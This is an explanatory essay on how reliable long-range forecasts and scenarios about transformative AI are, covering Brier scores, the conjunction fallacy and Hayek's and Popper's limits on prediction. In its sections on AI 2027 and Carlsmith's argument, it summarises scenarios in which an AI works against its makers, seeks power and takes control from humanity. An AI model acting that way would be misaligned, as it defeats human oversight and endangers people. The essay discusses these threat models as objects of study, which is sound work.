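# How reliable are long-range forecasts and scenarios for AI and other transformative technologies?

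## What forecasts and scenarios claim, and how they are judged

Long-range forecasting is the attempt to predict events a decade or more ahead. Demographers, energy planners and military staffs have long practised it, and one of its most disputed subjects today is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many of these forecasts are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems able to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They found that over five years expert estimates of its arrival had moved from the middle of the century towards the near term. Officials, investors and laboratory heads have to decide how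 much to rely on such dates, and that depends in part on what kind of claim the forecaster is making.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast gives a probability for an event that someone can later check. "There is a 60% chance that an AI system will score at least 85% on this test by December" is a forecast, but "AI will change everything" is not, because no outcome would show it to be false. The event needs a definition as well as a date, because events that sound alike can get very different forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of the full automation of labour only by 2116.

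A projection states what follows if some trend or assumption holds. Climate scientists distinguish projections from predictions. The California Public Utilities Commission's glossary, *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms*, defines a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, and a climate projection as the climate's simulated response to an assumed course of emissions. Cutting emissions does not refute a projection of severe warming under rising emissions. A projection becomes a forecast only when someone adds a probability that its assumption will hold.

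A scenario is a story of how events could unfold. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, says scenarios should rest on coherent and internally consistent assumptions and are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Writers on AI use the word more loosely. Some present a scenario as a prediction, some as one example of a possible future, and some as a planning exercise, and each of these is judged by a different kind of error.

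When an author offers a scenario as a prediction, it is wrong if the events do not happen, or happen well outside the dates the author thought likely, even if the reasoning behind it was sensible.

A scenario offered as one example among many will almost certainly not happen exactly as described, so a mismatch with events is no objection to it. It can be faulted for including an impossible step or a character who acts against every known interest. A set of scenarios can also fail by leaving out the future that occurs. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five possible courses for the technology in *Advanced AI*, including a plateau in capabilities. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, describes the five as "not predictive". But the scenarios are meant to map the plausible range, so a course of events unlike all five would still count against the set.

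Planners can rehearse with a scenario even if it is quite improbable. Sarma and colleagues point to defence staffs, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and who look for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding. Such an exercise fails if it trains people for decisions they never face or doesn't prepare them for the decisions they have to make.

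Some of these standards are much stricter than others, and an author can switch between them. For example, someone whose prediction has not come true by its stated date can say it was only ever an illustration, a claim that could hardly fail. Readers therefore need to know how the author meant the claim to be read before the results come in.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. It rained half the time when the forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they had put it below 20%. They could tell wetter periods from drier ones, but their higher probabilities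 were much too high.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be unhelpful. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score that also rewards distinguishing the rainy days from the dry ones. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out the form now common for yes-or-no events. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and that number, averaged over all the forecasts, so a lower score is better.

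Take a forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which is 81 times as bad. A forecaster who makes ten such forecasts and sees nine come true averages 0.09, nearly all of it from the single miss. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original formula counts the gap for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double these.)

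Brier worried that forecasters might state whatever would earn the best score instead of what they believed. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome removes that incentive. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100%, she scores 0 when it rains and 1 when it does not, so she can expect a worse score of 0.30. Any other number also does worse, on average, than 70%.

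A high score on easy questions is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts how J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" in 1884, of which 96.6% were correct. That percentage was high almost entirely because tornadoes are rare. Within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, and he missed 23 other tornadoes.

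A forecaster can also get a good Brier score without skill when the event is rare. The base rate (the event's frequency in a set of past cases) was 1.8% for Finley's tornadoes, and a forecaster who gave that probability every time would average about 0.018. For this reason, NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, warns in its training material against comparing Brier scores across different samples. It recommends a skill score, which is the proportion by which a forecaster improves on a standard forecast such as the base rate. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's scale, about 55% better than the best constant forecast, which would have scored 0.42.

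AI forecasts are prone to Finley's mistake. Someone who gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving in each year from 1960 to 2020 would have a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0001 without having shown any ability to tell when AGI is close. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts, which any calibration test needs, among the field's main weaknesses. Because AGI can arrive at most once, forecasters have to build a track record on smaller questions that resolve earlier, and whether skill on those carries over to AGI is a matter of judgement.

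### Median and mode

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a named capability. Properly stated, it gives probabilities over many years, but people usually reduce it to one date. This is commonly either the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening, or the mode, the most likely date.

The mode and median of a forecast can be years apart. A forecaster in 2025 might give a capability a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029, which is the median. She could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while believing there is a 70% chance that the capability won't have arrived by the end of it. Timelines often have this lopsided shape because the event cannot arrive before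 today but can arrive very late.

### AI 2027

That distinction matters for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published on 3 April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. *AI 2027* describes in dated instalments how AI could overtake human ability by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had written a shorter scenario of the same kind in 2021, wrote the content with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the development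 of AGI, and on comments from more than 100 people.

In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up AI research, with a Chinese rival close behind. By March 2027 it has a system that outperforms the best human programmers. By August it has one that outperforms the best humans at every kind of AI research task, and by December one that does so at all cognitive work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 51*, the story splits into two endings when people discover that the system Agent-4 is "adversarially misaligned", meaning that it works against its makers' aims. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going and humans lose control. In the "slowdown" ending, it stops to build a safer system, and the AI Futures Project's *Our first project* calls the result "utopia (sort of)".

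The two endings of AI 2027 do not have quite the same standing. The authors reached the race ending by following their method, without aiming for a particular outcome. They wrote the other afterwards to depict a more hopeful outcome, and they say in the *Footnotes* that this was harder because they were trying to reach a good result from a difficult starting point.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and is not a recommendation. (The group describes the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation and not a prediction.) But they also call *AI 2027* one of many possible futures and compare the work to the US military's war games over Taiwan, so their introduction presents the scenario as a prediction, a possible future and an exercise. Given its stated goal, *AI 2027* should be judged first on its accuracy, and it includes forecasts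 specific enough to check. It forecast that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since graded and revised their forecasts.

The year in the title of AI 2027 was the authors' mode, or single most likely year, for the arrival of AGI. Their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to AI 2027's notes, so each of them thought it more likely than not that 2027 would end without AGI. This information was in a footnote at publication, and they moved it to the foreword in November 2025 after repeated misunderstandings. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspapers that took the group to be confident of 2027, and others that compared the old mode with a newer median and reported the whole difference as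 a change of mind. The group concedes that it had not displayed the figures prominently. The absence of AGI at the end of 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against the authors' timelines, and somewhat stronger evidence against the particular story they told.

### When a few years is a long range

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, sets the threshold for a long-range forecast at ten years, though the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* entry notes that there is no generally agreed definition. Distant forecasts are hard because the conditions they rest on have time to change. A technology that speeds up its own development can change those conditions quickly, so *AI 2027* belongs with long-range forecasts even though it looked less than three years ahead to its central events.

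For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends straight lines through past data on computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI systems in the scenario do much of the research themselves. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that going from a superhuman programmer to a superhuman researcher would take about three and a half years if only humans worked on the software. They then assumed that AI would multiply the pace of that work by 5 at the start of the step and by 25 at the end, which shortens it to about four months. By September 2027 the multiplier in the scenario is 50, or roughly a year of ordinary progress in algorithms every week. At that rate, ten weeks would bring about a decade of progress, unless the research reached its limits first.

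Forecast errors grow as the pace of progress increases. *AI 2027* says the developments it assigns to 2027 could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower, so that year's events might take anywhere from under three months to five years. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page calls April 2027, two years after publication, the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, and the project starts its tabletop exercise there. If AI does not accelerate research in this way, forecasting the late 2020s is an ordinary medium-range problem that trend lines may handle tolerably well. How far ahead counts as "long-range" therefore depends on whether AI will accelerate research, which is itself in dispute.

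People doubt such forecasts and scenarios for three main reasons. First, the facts that will decide how AI develops are spread among many engineers, officials, investors and users, often unspoken, and no forecaster knows them all. Second, forecasts are sometimes wrong, even when well-informed people are sure of them. Third, a model may use an equation that does not describe the world, however carefully the trend was measured. Sceptics can raise any of these objections to a prediction that AI will end in catastrophe. The objections also appear to apply to predictions that AI will bring safety and abundance, or that little will happen, but it is an open question whether they weaken the optimist's case as much as the pessimist's.

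## Why added detail makes a scenario more persuasive and less probable

A scenario such as AI 2027 is a long list of claims joined by "and". The whole story comes true only if every claim in it comes true, so the story can't be more probable than its least probable part. Mathematicians call this the conjunction rule. For two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Adding an event B to a story A multiplies the story's probability by the probability of B given A. That probability is never more than 1, so the addition either lowers the story's probability or leaves it unchanged.

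Adding many steps to a scenario greatly lowers its probability. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the full sequence is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each step has an 80% chance instead, that falls to about 11%. A reader could find every step convincing and not notice that the full scenario will probably not happen.

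### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), tested whether people follow this rule when they judge scenarios. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The rest estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year.

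The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together, using geometric means, which suit very small probabilities better than ordinary averages. The forecasters who read the longer story rated it more than three times as likely, even though it includes the break. Adding a dramatic rise in oil prices to a 30% fall in American oil consumption had a similar but smaller effect, raising the average from 0.22% to 0.36%. Students made the same mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people, estimating a 2.2% chance of one anywhere in North America and a 3.1% chance of one caused by an earthquake in California.

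No forecaster saw both versions of a question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that people who saw only the break therefore had no reason to read it as "a break without an invasion", so that misreading can't explain the result. But because each forecaster saw only one version, none of them contradicted herself. Perhaps those who judged the break alone made no logical error and just failed to imagine a crisis over Poland, a real danger that the longer question brought to the others' minds.

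People also break the rule when they see both statements together, so that can't be the whole explanation. Tversky and Kahneman described a man, Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and asked 115 students whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The longer statement was chosen by 58% of them. In another version, the person over 55 was an unrelated man, Mr G., and only 29% made the error. So the link between age and heart attacks accounted for much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than to judge how likely the two are together, and that the first probability, which is higher, pulls up their estimate of the second.

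Well-made scenarios are full of such links, because most events in them have a cause described a few paragraphs earlier. In further experiments, Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to make an action seem more likely if it explains the action, is fairly plausible and had not already occurred to the reader. Good storytellers look for such motives. In AI 2027, a Chinese rival makes OpenBrain's haste easier to believe. Yet "OpenBrain hurries because of a Chinese rival" is less probable than "OpenBrain hurries", since a company can hurry for other reasons.

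Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main tool for estimating probabilities. Besides the persuasive effect of detail, they noted that people can easily picture a careful plan succeeding through a series of likely steps. Failure can be just as probable, but it may happen in many different ways, each unlikely, and no single story shows their combined probability.

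### When multiplication misleads

A sceptic can abuse the conjunction rule by splitting a forecast into many steps, giving each a modest probability and multiplying them to get a result near zero. Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (March 2016) is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

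Yudkowsky mainly objects that people forget to condition each step's probability on the earlier steps having happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth are better. Yudkowsky argues that even people who know this seldom revise their estimates enough for a surprise they have only imagined.

Suppose a candidate faces six stages and is equally likely to be strong, with a 95% chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 40% chance. His average chance at each stage is 67.5%, and raising that to the sixth power gives 9%. But his true chance of surviving all six is half of 0.95⁶ plus half of 0.4⁶, or 37%. The first calculation is too low by a factor of four because it treats the stages as independent, when all six depend on whether he is strong or weak.

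People also list stages as necessary when the outcome could happen without them, though Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case. And they avoid extreme probabilities. To match the market's 74%, a forecaster would have needed to give Trump about 90% and 80% at the last two stages, which Yudkowsky says would have sounded very overconfident. If forecasters won't go much above 80% for any stage, their final estimate depends mostly on how many stages they list.

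The outcome alone is weak evidence against Silver's estimate, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky allows that a low starting estimate might have been reasonable. The jump from 25% to 74% on the last two stages is better evidence that the stages were linked, but part of it could reflect campaign news nobody could have foreseen in August.

Yudkowsky also criticized the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied a long list of probabilities to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he knew of no other likely route to success. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. His request is fair, because one spectacularly wrong forecast is little evidence of how often the method fails.

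But a reader of the exchange showed how hard it is to condition probabilities properly. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful field, which would also be better at revival. Kaufman would have had to account for this in about 30 separate probabilities.

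### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind about AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith split the danger into six premises, estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied the probabilities to reach about a 5% risk of existential catastrophe by 2070. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

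Others then estimated the probabilities of the same premises. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, gave his estimates in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The company Good Judgment collected estimates from superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith reported their median estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

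| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Versions that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting versions that do | 40% | 90% | 58% |
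| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | **5%** | **69%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith had anticipated much of the multi-stage criticism. He called his result a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident or built one out of scientific curiosity. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The six-premise version gave about 1% when he used low probabilities and about 40% when he used high ones.

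Soares objected that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will tend towards 50% on each premise, which produces about 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares feared that the format had largely determined it. He also objected that the argument makes catastrophe depend on a whole chain of events, while survival needs only one of those events not to happen. The same method can make survival look unlikely. If survival requires 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, with chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, its probability is only 22.5%. Soares offered these numbers as an illustration, not as his own view.

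In his reply, Carlsmith pointed out that humanity might survive without all three. In his view, some claims really are chains of steps, and a forecaster has to judge which. For example, multiplying the probabilities correctly gives a tiny chance of being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Where one underlying cause connects several steps, he recommended making that cause a separate premise. He partly conceded the point about the fifth premise, saying he had been thinking of revising it because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may well be one in which it can take over completely.

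The number of premises explains little of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates. Carlsmith gets about 5% with either six premises or three, while Soares gets 69% with six and 77% with three. Soares's six-premise estimate is more than 13 times Carlsmith's. Two premises, the difficulty of building safe systems and the step from damage to disempowerment, together account for a factor of more than five, and there the two disagree about AI and about how societies respond to disasters. However, Carlsmith's three-premise version is a weak test of his own caution because he already knew his six-premise answer. If he tends to choose moderate numbers, he could have done so both times.

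The superforecasters' answers fit the criticism a little better. They put the overall risk at 1%, five times the figure given by multiplying their answers to the separate premises. But these are group medians, and multiplying the median answers to each premise need not give the median overall estimate. Much of the gap between the superforecasters and Carlsmith also comes from the last premise, on whether losing control to AI would be a catastrophe at all, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics. He moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters, partly because their written arguments had not persuaded him.

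By then Carlsmith had raised his own estimate. In May 2022 he added a note to the report putting the risk above 10%, at least double his figure from 13 months earlier. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, still gives a double-digit percentage, though for a more loosely defined catastrophe.

A forecast that later doubles was not necessarily careless. In another essay, Carlsmith explains that a consistent forecaster can think there is up to a 50% chance that her probability will later double, but no more. If she is at 5% today and sees a 60% chance of being at 10% or more next year, her expected estimate for next year is at least 6%, so her estimate today should already be that high. He calls it a warning sign when someone who thinks disaster unlikely keeps getting more worried, because such a person should mostly expect reassuring evidence.

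### Many routes and many years

An outcome can be likely even if each story of how it could happen is unlikely. Suppose a disaster could come about by ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of disaster is about 40%, even though a critic would be right to call each route unlikely. For the same reason, finding a weak step in AI 2027 lowers the probability of that scenario much more than it lowers the overall probability of losing control of AI.

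Adding up routes to an outcome can also mislead. If all ten depend on the same condition, they may all happen together or not at all, and the chance that at least one happens could be as low as 5%. A long list of overlapping dangers can therefore make a risk look too large, just as a long list of steps can make it look too small. Soares acknowledges that arguments for safety can have the same problem. Six ways to avoid a catastrophe, each with a 50% chance of working, make safety look 98% certain if they are treated as independent.

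The same arithmetic applies to a risk that returns every year, because each year is another opportunity for the event to happen. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the formula. If the chance in each year is f and the years are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

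With a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, the chance of at least one such war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts that give the wrong answer. Some people add the yearly figures and conclude that war is certain, while others average them and conclude that the risk for the century is still 1%. Adding is nearly accurate over short periods (5% instead of 4.9% over five years) but gives far too high a figure over long ones. Averaging underestimates the risk over any period longer than a year. People are tempted to average because they tend to think of a danger as a fixed trait. Once they have judged a government to be aggressive, for example, they may give much the same probability of war for 5 years as for 25.

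The forecaster who gave AGI a 1% chance in each year from 1960 to 2020 had an almost perfect Brier score. Taken together, though, her yearly forecasts implied close to even odds (roughly 45%) that AGI would arrive by the end of the period.

Years are rarely independent, however. Suppose an analyst thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is equally likely to be 2% or zero. Her estimate for next year is 1%, the same as before, but her estimate for the century is half of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 43%, because each decade without nuclear war is some evidence that the annual risk is zero. The 63.4% figure is right only if the risk is actually 1% every year.

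### What a false story can still get right

Many of the details in AI 2027 could change without affecting its argument. The leading company could have a different name or reach each stage a few months later. Other claims matter more:

- **Direction:** AI does a growing share of AI research.
- **Order:** AI surpasses the best programmers before it surpasses the best researchers.
- **Speed:** the later stages take months, not decades.
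- **Mechanism:** better AI speeds up the work that produces still better AI.

Thousands of different stories share these claims, so each claim is far more probable than any one of the stories. A claim could still be wrong if, for example, the mechanism is real but too weak to produce the speed.

Kokotajlo says his earlier scenario, from August 2021, got many things wrong. But he and his colleagues also credit it with predicting, more than a year before ChatGPT, that models would reason in written steps, that developers would use more computing power to produce each answer, and that governments would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips. A reader who dismissed the scenario in 2021 because no one can foresee five years in such detail would have been right that the whole story would not come true, but would have missed these three developments.

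Authors can name a scenario's core claims in advance and give each its own probability, so that they don't later pick out only the parts that came true.

A forecaster can also avoid error by being vague. "AI will affect the economy" is practically certain, so it doesn't help anyone decide anything. "AI will do most of today's office work by 2035" is much less probable, but a school or a pension fund could plan around it. Kokotajlo and colleagues found most claims about the future frustratingly vague and chose to be as concrete and quantitative as they could. They argue that writing out the full scenario raised questions they had not considered, and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right.

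A detail is worth including when a decision depends on it, even though it makes the scenario less probable. A government considering whether to inspect AI laboratories needs to know whether progress could speed up within months, because inspectors take time to recruit and train, but it doesn't need to know which laboratory will be ahead in March.

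## Dispersed knowledge and the limits it sets on prediction

A forecaster who leaves out every unnecessary detail still has to get the rest right, and thousands of people may each hold a small part of what she needs to know. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known account of this problem, though he started by asking whether a government could plan an entire economy.

### Hayek on planning and prediction

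In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could ever have that information. Much of the knowledge that matters in an economy is about "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts change daily, and statistics leave them out. To produce a total, a statistician has to count goods as alike even if they differ in quality or location, though those differences may determine whether anyone can use the goods.

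Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning people use it without being able to put it into words. Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, an essay by the economist Lynne Kiesling, gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without knowing the physics.

Hayek argued against the planners that prices let people act on facts they don't know. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for it. The price rises, and tens of thousands of users economise on tin, though hardly any of them know why the price rose. An outside observer who heard about the shortage could predict that people would use less tin, but not which of them would cut back most.

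Hayek distinguished these two kinds of prediction in "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964) and again in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). In the lecture, he borrowed the scientist Warren Weaver's contrast between "unorganized complexity" and "organized complexity". In unorganized complexity, scientists can use statistics in place of facts about each part, as when a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. In organized complexity, which includes economies, the outcome also depends on how the particular parts connect. A forecaster would need full information about each part to predict a specific event in such a system. Without it, she can make only what Hayek called pattern predictions, which describe the general features of an outcome.

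He illustrated this with a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can find all that out. A spectator who knows the rules can still tell which game it is and what kinds of action to expect.

Hayek made a pattern prediction in his lecture, and he stressed that such predictions can turn out false. He argued that governments were holding unemployment down with ever-faster inflation, and that substantial unemployment would return once inflation stopped accelerating. He gave no date or figure. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982, as the Federal Reserve brought inflation down. But economists who rejected his explanation also expected disinflation to cause job losses, so the outcome did little to show that his theory was better than theirs. Because a pattern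 prediction is easier to get right than a detailed one, its success is weaker evidence for the theory behind it.

### Popper on the growth of knowledge

While Hayek was mostly concerned with knowledge that somebody already has, the philosopher Karl Popper was concerned with knowledge that nobody has yet. His book *The Poverty of Historicism* attacks theories, including Marxism, that claim to foresee the course of history. In his 1957 preface, quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper says he has since found a proof that such foresight is impossible "for strictly logical reasons". He argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

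No one can state today exactly what scientists will discover in 2035, because anyone who could would already have made the discovery.

Yet people can often predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. A drug company can budget on the assumption that a few of its hundred candidate drugs will work, even though it can't say which. AI 2027 does something similar when it extends past trends in test scores. This assumes that engineers will keep finding improvements, but it doesn't require knowing what they will be. Such a forecast fails if the improvements run out or if one of them is far larger than usual. So Popper's argument is a strong objection to predicting how future AI will work, but a weaker one to predicting how fast it will improve, provided that the improvement comes from many small discoveries.

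Popper limited his own conclusion too. He ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it, and he accepted that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions. Mises Wire describes a similar defence of Marx, that he meant only to identify tendencies and made no unconditional predictions. Many AI scenario writers could defend their work the same way. Kokotajlo and colleagues would find it harder to defend AI 2027 like this, because they aimed for predictive accuracy and put dates on the events.

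### The argument against detailed scenarios

Together, Hayek and Popper suggest an argument against any detailed account of what a technology will do:

1. The effects of a new technology depend on local, tacit and not-yet-discovered knowledge.
2. No forecaster has that knowledge.
3. A detailed forecast requires it.

If all three premises are true, no one can make a reliable detailed forecast. The economist Tyler Cowen has similarly drawn on Hayek to argue against confident stories of AI catastrophe.

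Many outcomes depend on local knowledge, but not all do. Physical limits hold whatever anyone knows locally, so a data centre without electricity will not run. Hayek himself observed that economic totals are much steadier than the details beneath them. He thought this was because people keep adjusting, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver, and not because random errors cancel out.

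His explanation suggests that local accidents are least likely to change outcomes that many people could bring about, where each has a reason to act if another doesn't. Total spending on AI chips is partly like this, because if one company cancelled an order, its rivals might take the chips, unless investors lost confidence in all of them at once. At the turning point of AI 2027, by contrast, a few people at one company have to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, and nobody else can decide for them. Their decision could depend on what they have noticed and whom they trust, so an outsider would have little basis for confidence in either ending.

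No single forecaster has the necessary knowledge, but she may not need to hold it all herself. She can use a price that reflects facts she doesn't know, or combine her judgement with the judgements of people who know different things.

The weakest premise is that a detailed forecast requires all this knowledge. Hayek's 1945 essay was about planning, and planners need more precision than forecasters do. A planner who orders screws for a factory has to choose a number and a size, and if she chooses badly, the factory stops. A forecaster can say there is a 70% chance that demand for screws will rise. If she knows less, she can move her probability closer to the base rate or widen her range of dates, and still say something useful.

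A planner can at least order people to follow the plan, while a forecaster has to anticipate what they will choose. By 1974 Hayek was writing about prediction itself, so defenders of detailed scenarios can't dismiss him as only a critic of planning. His argument works well against confidence in a single detailed course of events. It still allows forecasters to assign probabilities to different outcomes, but it gives them a reason to keep those probabilities modest wherever a step depends on what a few people know or decide.

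### Pooling what forecasters know

Prediction markets apply Hayek's account of prices to forecasts. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens. If the contract costs 40 cents, someone with evidence that the event has a 60% chance can expect to profit by buying, and her purchases push the price up. Everyone else can then see the new price, even if they don't learn what she knew.

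However, prices reflect only people's decisions to buy or sell, as the Knowledge Problem essay points out. If an AI company forbids its engineers to bet on its products, what they know may never affect prices.

Prices in long-range prediction markets can also understate how likely an event is. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar in ten years is worth about 61 cents today. Unless the market pays interest on deposits, a buyer has no reason to pay more than 61 cents for a contract that pays a dollar in ten years, even if the event is certain to happen. Buyers have even less reason to bet on human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings.

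Another way to pool knowledge is to ask many people for probabilities and combine the answers. Tetlock and colleagues explain that the best way to combine them depends on why the forecasters disagree. Forecasters may have much the same information but make random errors when they turn it into a probability. Suppose the evidence supports 60%, and four people who have all seen it say 45%, 55%, 65% and 75%. Their average is 60%, because the errors cancel out.

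Averaging forecasts works badly when each forecaster knows something different. Suppose that companies of a certain kind launch a major product in 10% of years. One forecaster knows only that such a company has hired a sales team, another only that it has rented more computers, and a third only that it has booked a large hall. Assume that each fact is three times as likely if a launch is coming as if it isn't, and that the facts are otherwise unrelated.

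A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and each fact multiplies the odds by 3:

- With one fact, the odds are 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.
- With all three facts, the odds are 27 to 9, or a 75% chance.

Each forecaster therefore says 25%, so the average is also 25%, but someone who knew all three facts would say 75%. The average stays too close to the base rate because averaging counts three separate pieces of evidence as if they were one. If each forecaster instead had a different reason to doubt the launch, the average would be too high.

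Suppose instead that all three forecasters had read about the sales team in the same newspaper and knew nothing else. They would again say 25% each, and this time 25% would be correct. Because the forecasts are identical in the two cases, anyone combining them has to know or estimate how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Whoever combines them also needs the base rate, because all three forecasters have already used it and it should be counted only once.

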